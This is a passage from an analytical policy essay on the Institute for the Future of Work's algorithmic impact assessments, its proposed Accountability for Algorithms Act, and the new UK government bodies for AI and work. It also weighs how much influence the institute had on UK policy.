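IFOW's *April Newsletter* (2026) went further, saying that organisations treating AI as a "people-centred transformation" are "far more likely to succeed". Eight cases can't establish that, particularly without a comparison group, and organisations that agree to let researchers in are probably better run than most. IFOW had also helped to guide the changes it was studying, and the CIPD's members stand to gain if employers decide that AI is a matter for personnel departments as well as IT. The cases are more useful as descriptions of how adoption happens, and they weren't designed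 to test the GWAIA.

On 21 September 2026 IFOW launched a study of workers' rights and representation, announced in its *Governing the Innovation Ecosystem*. The study builds on the Review's archetypes of automation and examines why some groups of workers are more exposed to monitoring and control. Its main finding concerns "perceived rights", meaning whether workers understand their legal rights and feel able to use them to question changes at work. IFOW says perceived rights and access to representation affect whether automation improves people's jobs.

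This is plausible. The mother at the warehouse may be entitled to ask what data the software holds about her, but that won't help if she doesn't know she can or thinks she will lose shifts for asking. The announcement gives no sample size or estimate of the effect, so it is hard to say how much perceived rights matter. Cause and effect are also difficult to separate, since a considerate employer may both tell staff about their rights and introduce technology carefully.

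### Objections and IFOW's replies

No law requires an employer to carry out a GWAIA, and the employers most willing to do it are probably those whose workers need it least. IFOW responds partly with a business case, arguing that bad jobs are associated with more absence, illness and staff turnover, all of which cost firms money. That argument should persuade a hospital that can't find nurses, but it is less likely to persuade a warehouse that can replace agency staff within a day. IFOW also wants a legal duty to carry out assessments. *Regulating AI at Work* (2026), a set of proposals from Oxford, would also make assessments of algorithmic management compulsory every year.

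Employers who take part assess themselves. They choose whom to consult, and they have already decided they want the software. IFOW relies on documentation, worker involvement and the forum to keep them honest. A technical audit could be a further check, but IFOW acknowledges in its catalogue entry that the guidance doesn't specify how to choose a good auditor. A firm could hire a lenient one, or one the supplier recommends.

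Small firms have a different problem, a lack of time. At a parliamentary event reported by IFOW, a Canadian official said an assessment should involve developers, suppliers, lawyers, privacy specialists, managers and affected employees. If the fixed work took 80 hours, that would be 24 minutes per employee at the 200-person warehouse and more than five hours per employee at a firm of 15. IFOW's proportionality check is meant to keep burdens reasonable. It spares firms from assessing trivial software, but it doesn't help a small firm with a risky system, such as a care agency whose software sets its carers' hours. Few small firms can borrow a personnel department, as the company in the case study did.

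Consultation can also be ineffective when workers have little power. Someone on a zero-hours contract may not want to criticise a scheduling system in front of the person who controls the schedule. The union guides are IFOW's best answer, because a representative can speak for people who would rather not be named and can take an unresolved dispute into bargaining. But most private-sector workers in Britain don't belong to a union, and for them IFOW's workplace forum depends on an employer willing to set it up and listen to it.

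IFOW gives employers questions to ask software suppliers before buying. It acknowledges that employers can only use what suppliers disclose, and its 2022 review found that few disclosed much. It hopes that responsible buyers will change the market by asking. Large buyers might manage this, but a supplier can refuse to answer the managers of a single warehouse, who must then buy without the information or go without the software.

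IFOW recommends continuous evaluation because systems can change after deployment. This works better than an annual review alone, since a supplier can update online software overnight and staff may notice the difference within a week. General-purpose AI is harder to assess. In its 2020 method, IFOW assumed that someone chose the training data, the outcome and the variables for a particular purpose, and that an assessor could review those choices. An employer that uses a chatbot to rank job applications has chosen only the product and the instructions. The most reliable way to assess such a system is to track what happens to the people it ranks, which the employer can do only if it keeps records of them and checks again whenever the model changes.

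## What laws and institutions has the institute proposed, and has UK policy followed?

More than two years before it published the GWAIA, IFOW was asking Parliament to make such assessments compulsory. No government has taken up its proposed law, the Accountability for Algorithms Act, although ministers consulted in 2026 on a narrower duty. Policy has come closer to IFOW's proposals for new institutions. The government opened a Future of Work Unit in January 2026 and appointed a Minister for the Future of Work that July, but it is hard to show that IFOW caused either decision.

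### The Accountability for Algorithms Act

The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) proposed an Accountability for Algorithms Act in October 2020 in *Mind the Gap*, the final report of its Equality Task Force. In a summary, *An Accountability for Algorithms Act* (2020), it argued that workplace algorithms fall between data protection law, which gives people rights over information about themselves, and equality law, which lets them sue after someone has discriminated against them. IFOW thought neither did enough to make companies check in advance whether their software would disadvantage a group. A rejected job applicant sees only her own rejection, while a pattern of disadvantage may appear only across thousands of applications. IFOW therefore wanted a "group right to know", so that unions and campaign groups could make employers explain how their use of data affects equality.

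In SCL's *Please! Save us from your mutant algorithms!* (2020), the lawyer Chris Kemp picked out four proposed duties for organisations that develop or use algorithms: to assess the effects, make reasonable adjustments in response, cooperate with others in the supply chain, and consider reducing inequalities of income and place when making strategic decisions. The last duty is weak, since a board can consider inequality without changing its plans. Kemp thought the proposals timely after that summer's row over exam grades set by algorithm, but wondered how much attention a government busy with Covid and Brexit would give them.

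David Davis, a Conservative former minister, supported the Act in The Times. Prospect (2020), a union for professional and technical staff that had contributed to the report, also supported it.

In its own review of bias that autumn, the CDEI, then the government's advisory body on AI and data, recommended clearer guidance on applying existing equality law. Thomas, one of the review's three independent advisers, supported its findings but wrote in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Accountability for algorithms* that it should have told the government to legislate.

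### "The Amazonian Era" and the parliamentary inquiry

In May 2021 IFOW published *The Amazonian Era*, in which Gilbert and Thomas argued that methods from the gig economy had spread to essential services, where software increasingly set people's targets and hours. About 49% of the workers they surveyed felt less fulfilled after changes to their work in the previous five years, 55.7% felt less valued by their employer, and 38% felt less valued by society.

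These figures are weak evidence about algorithms. The respondents appear to have been members of Usdaw, the shop workers' union, and the funder's summary gives percentages but not the number of respondents. A change in the past five years could also have come from a new manager, a cut in staff or the pandemic. The survey shows that many of these workers were unhappy with how their jobs had changed, but not how much of that was due to software.

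The report did help to start an inquiry by the All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) on the Future of Work, an informal group of MPs and peers without a select committee's powers. Davis chaired it with the Labour MP Clive Lewis and the Labour peer Jim Knight, and IFOW was its research partner. The group's main recommendation in *The New Frontier*, published in November 2021, was the Accountability for Algorithms Act. On 3 December, IFOW published *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), a policy paper and toolkit.

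### What the proposed duty would require

The APPG wanted companies and public bodies to "undertake, disclose and act on" an algorithmic impact assessment. The duty would apply to those designing a system as well as those using it. At the hypothetical warehouse from the previous section, it would cover the supplier who built the shift software and the managers who bought it.

The duty would apply to systems with significant effects on work or workers, including those that determine who gets work and on what terms. The shift software would qualify because it affects people's income, but a spam filter presumably would not. The assessment would begin at the design stage and continue as long as anyone used the system. It would always cover equality and include some independent evaluation, which would partly answer the objection that the GWAIA lets employers assess their own systems.

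Workers would have a right to an explanation of the system's purpose, outcomes and significant effects. In one passage the APPG proposed giving them a summary of the assessment, and in another the whole document. Managers writing a summary could leave out a risk they had decided to accept.

Developers told the inquiry that full explanations could expose their intellectual property and help workers "game" the software. They have a point, because pickers who learn that a program counts only items per minute may leave the heavy boxes for someone else. But workers can't challenge a target if they don't know how the software sets it. The APPG proposed layered explanations, in which regulators could ask for sensitive details that workers would not see.

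The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which the data protection, competition and communications regulators work together, would handle enforcement. The equality regulator and a new enforcement body for employment rights would join it. The forum could suspend a system, impose conditions on its use, create certification schemes and issue statutory guidance. The APPG didn't list fines among these powers, so suspension would be the main threat. That is a severe penalty for a firm that uses software to schedule 200 people, so regulators might hesitate to impose it over an incomplete assessment.

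IFOW would require an assessment before first use, earlier than the yearly one in Oxford's June 2026 proposals, but it sets no dates for later assessments. An annual deadline is easier to enforce because a regulator can see at once who has missed it. A sensible law would probably require an assessment before first use and another every year.

### What has happened to the law

Labour came to power in 2024 planning laws on employment rights and AI, which might have included some of these ideas. Both plans disappointed IFOW, which wrote in *Farewell 2025, Welcome 2026* (2025) that AI at work "was not a focus" of the Employment Rights Bill, which Parliament had just passed, and that the government had withdrawn its promise of an overarching AI Act in 2026. IFOW concluded that progress might have to come through secondary legislation, guidance and rules for particular sectors.

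The government has dealt with workplace surveillance separately. Labour's Plan to Make Work Pay promised that employers would consult and negotiate with unions or elected staff representatives before introducing surveillance technology. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Workplace surveillance technologies* confirms that this commitment is not part of the Employment Rights Act. Kate Dearden, then a junior business minister, promised a public consultation in a written answer on 9 June 2026 (Dearden 2026, *Conditions of Employment*), and the government launched it on 8 July.

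*UK Government Consults on Workplace Monitoring Technologies* (Margolis and Drury, 2026) describes three options: a statutory code of practice with supporting guidance, a new legal duty to consult and negotiate, or guidance alone. According to BDBF's *Government launches consultation on regulating workplace monitoring technologies* (2026), the consultation covers digital tools that collect, track, analyse or make decisions using data about workers, so it would include the warehouse's shift software.

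The legal duty comes closest to what IFOW wanted. Employers would have to negotiate before introducing the technology, and Global Workplace Insider's *Government consultation on new workplace monitoring technologies rules* (2026) explains that workers would enforce the duty through employment tribunals. A tribunal could make protective awards, the payments that employers already owe staff if they fail to consult on mass redundancies. An award of ten days' pay at £100 a day to each of the warehouse's 200 workers would cost the firm £200,000.

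For workers with a strong union, the government's option could be more useful than an impact assessment, because managers would have to bargain with them. IFOW's Act offered a vaguer right to be "involved". But under the government's option, the warehouse's supplier would have no duties and no regulator could suspend the software. Representatives would also negotiate with less information if nobody had first worked out whose hours were likely to fall.

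The consultation closed on 30 September. The TUC has published its response, and the government does not appear to have announced which option it will choose.

### The case against a new duty

Much of the law that IFOW wants may already exist. According to the law firm Birketts' *New rules for workplace monitoring*, the government accepts that data protection, equality, employment, human rights, and health and safety law all apply to workplace monitoring. Data protection law already requires an impact assessment when an organisation's use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk, so an employer could reasonably question the need for a second one.

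Helen Mountfield, a barrister and IFOW ally who co-chaired the Future of Work Commission, told the APPG that the Equality Act does not generally oblige employers or software designers to think about discrimination in advance. A data protection assessment is done in advance, but the employer doesn't have to publish it and must seek workers' views only "where appropriate". It also concentrates on risks from the use of personal data, and may barely cover whether a job becomes duller or more rushed. These are real gaps, but closing them may not require a whole new Act. Parliament could extend the existing assessment to cover the quality of work and require employers to give staff a summary.

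Cost is a better objection, especially for small firms. A duty on suppliers to do the technical part of an assessment would help. If that part takes 200 hours and a supplier has 500 customers, the supplier could do it once and save its customers 100,000 hours between them. Each employer would still have to examine how the software affects its own staff, because only the employer can do that.

Ministers may worry most about slower adoption. The UK government's *Workplace monitoring technologies consultation* sets the pledge to consult and negotiate beside the Chancellor's ambition for the UK to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country. IFOW replies that clear rules give businesses confidence and that involving workers produces better systems. The Review's survey of executives only weakly supports the second claim. An assessment is also meant to cause some delay, because the warehouse can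 change a harmful rule more cheaply before it buys the software than after 80 people have lost shifts. The duty is easiest to defend for systems that affect pay, hours or dismissal, and much harder to defend if it covers every program that records something about a worker.

### What AI suppliers learn from their customers

IFOW's newest proposal concerns the know-how that AI suppliers can gain from their customers' staff. Suppose an accountancy firm uses an AI agent to draft tax returns, and its senior staff correct thousands of mistakes. Their corrections show how experienced accountants think. If the supplier uses them to improve its model, it can sell some of that expertise to the firm's competitors, or to clients who then no longer need an accountant.

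Gilbert and 11 co-authors set out this concern in the Institute for the Future of Work's *Economic Sovereignty and the Question of Post-Deployment Training*, published on 16 April 2026. They argue that each existing law covers only part of the problem. Data protection law, for example, covers information about the accountants but not the firm's method for spotting a doubtful expense. Trade secrets law may protect that method for the firm that owns it, but it gives the accountants no share in its value. The government's monitoring consultation is unlikely to fill the gap, because it concerns data about workers.

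The authors call these early findings and say that suppliers "may be" capturing valuable knowledge. How much they capture depends partly on contracts, and business customers can often get a promise that the supplier won't train on their data. Gilbert's team wants future rules to cover the whole chain from AI developer to workplace, through a mix of law, institutions and industrial policy. The proposal is still a research agenda and is far less specific than the 2020 Act. A useful next step would be to examine a sample of contracts to see what suppliers are allowed to keep.

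### A unit, an institute and a minister

In the final report of the Pissarides Review, published in January 2025, IFOW called for a Future of Work Unit at the centre of government and a "revitalised" ministerial post. It wanted the unit to bring together policy on AI, industry, employment, skills and wellbeing, because no department could manage the change alone.

A year later, on 28 January 2026, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, announced the AI and the Future of Work Unit. Markson (2026), in *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched*, reported that it would monitor AI's effects on the economy and jobs, advise on when new policies were needed, and lead a cross-government programme to prepare for those effects. Gilbert joined its expert panel, as did Mike Clancy, the general secretary of Prospect. One important difference from IFOW's plan was that the unit belonged to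 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) rather than to the centre of government.

It was a separate body for just over four months before the government merged it on 8 June into the AI Economics Institute, a joint research organisation of DSIT and the Treasury. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026), the new institute will collect evidence on AI's effects on productivity, jobs and growth, and model what might happen next. Simon Johnson, the Nobel Prize-winning economist, chairs it. More than 20 large companies have agreed to share data on how they use AI, and Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have promised to collaborate. The shared data could provide much better evidence than the Review's survey of executives.

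IFOW presents the institute as a further step in the direction the Review recommended, which is true of the research. But IFOW had wanted a unit that would coordinate policy, and the institute "is not a policy-setting body": its remit leaves policy to departments.

Andy Burnham's new government reorganised ministerial roles again in July. It appointed Kate Dearden as Minister for the Future of Work on 21 July, in the renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (UK government, *Kate Dearden MP*). She used to work for the trade union Community. The UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) lists Kanishka Narayan as Minister for Artificial Intelligence, with the right to attend Cabinet.

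The government also abolished DSIT. The government's *Machinery of Government changes* moved AI strategy to the Cabinet Office and created an AI Taskforce there, but did not mention the AI Economics Institute. Two weeks later, MPs on the science committee complained that they still didn't know where DSIT's teams would go, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs*. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies Whitehall, called DSIT "a department that made sense".

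IFOW now has the minister it asked for, and AI strategy is at the centre of government, but responsibility for work is still divided. Dearden is in the business department, while the UK government's *Minister of State (Minister for Employment)* lists AI's impact on the labour market as a responsibility of Andrew Western at the Department for Work and Pensions. The taskforce's remit, set out in the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, emphasises public services and growth. If AI starts to eliminate jobs in call centres, it isn't obvious whether Dearden, Western or the taskforce should act first.

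### How much of this was IFOW's doing?

The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) takes some of the credit for the new unit and ministers. Its *Building government capacity for the future of work* (2026) sets them beside the Review's recommendations and says IFOW is "proud to have supported the development of government machinery". The timing fits this claim, and IFOW had access to the people involved. Patrick Vallance, then science minister, gave the keynote speech at IFOW's launch of the Review's final report, and he now chairs the AI Taskforce. IFOW also says it co-hosted expert discussions with DSIT as the unit developed.

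This makes some influence likely, but it doesn't show that the government would have acted differently without IFOW. Ministers chose Gilbert for the panel when they announced the unit, so her appointment is better evidence of her influence on its later work than on the decision to create it. Labour had also used the title well before the Review reported, for Angela Rayner, its shadow secretary of state for the future of work from 2021.

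The official papers show little sign of IFOW's influence. When it launched the unit, the government published *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026), whose 21 footnotes cite the International Monetary Fund, McKinsey, Anthropic and many academics, but not IFOW or the Pissarides Review. For AI adoption, the government used an official estimate that about one in five firms use or plan to use AI, rather than the Review's figure of 79%. Its policy paper on the AI Economics Institute doesn't mention IFOW either.

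Parliamentarians have cited IFOW more readily. IFOW's *Minister for Employment welcomes new All-Party Parliamentary Group* quotes the Scottish National Party MP Kirsten Oswald citing the institute's analysis and its proposed Act in Parliament. The APPG adopted the proposal almost whole, but it was hardly independent, since IFOW was its research partner.

Other organisations wanted many of the same things. The TUC had asked for a right to consultation on high-risk AI before the APPG recommended one, and the government's current pledge to negotiate with unions looks more like the TUC's demand than the assessment duty IFOW proposed. The Commons work and pensions committee had called for a national strategy on automation and work. Influence's *June AI policy update* (2026) names the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, among those who had argued for better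 forecasts of AI's economic impact. These groups' contributions are hard to separate from IFOW's because the groups overlap with it. Prospect helped with the 2020 report, for example, and IFOW lists the TUC's Kate Bell on the Review's steering group.

IFOW's influence is clearest in London. The Mayor set up an AI and Jobs Taskforce with the technology entrepreneur Martha Lane Fox as chair and Thomas as her deputy, and IFOW gathered much of the evidence. The members included people from the TUC, the public-service union UNISON and the Ada Lovelace Institute. According to IFOW's *AI and Jobs Taskforce*, the Mayor accepted all three recommendations: an early-warning system for changes in the job market, a partnership of employers, workers and educators to redesign jobs, and a scheme in which young Londoners work with employers on real business problems. Thomas helped write these proposals, so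 IFOW clearly contributed to them. But the Mayor can't change employment law, and the partnership will depend on employers choosing to join.
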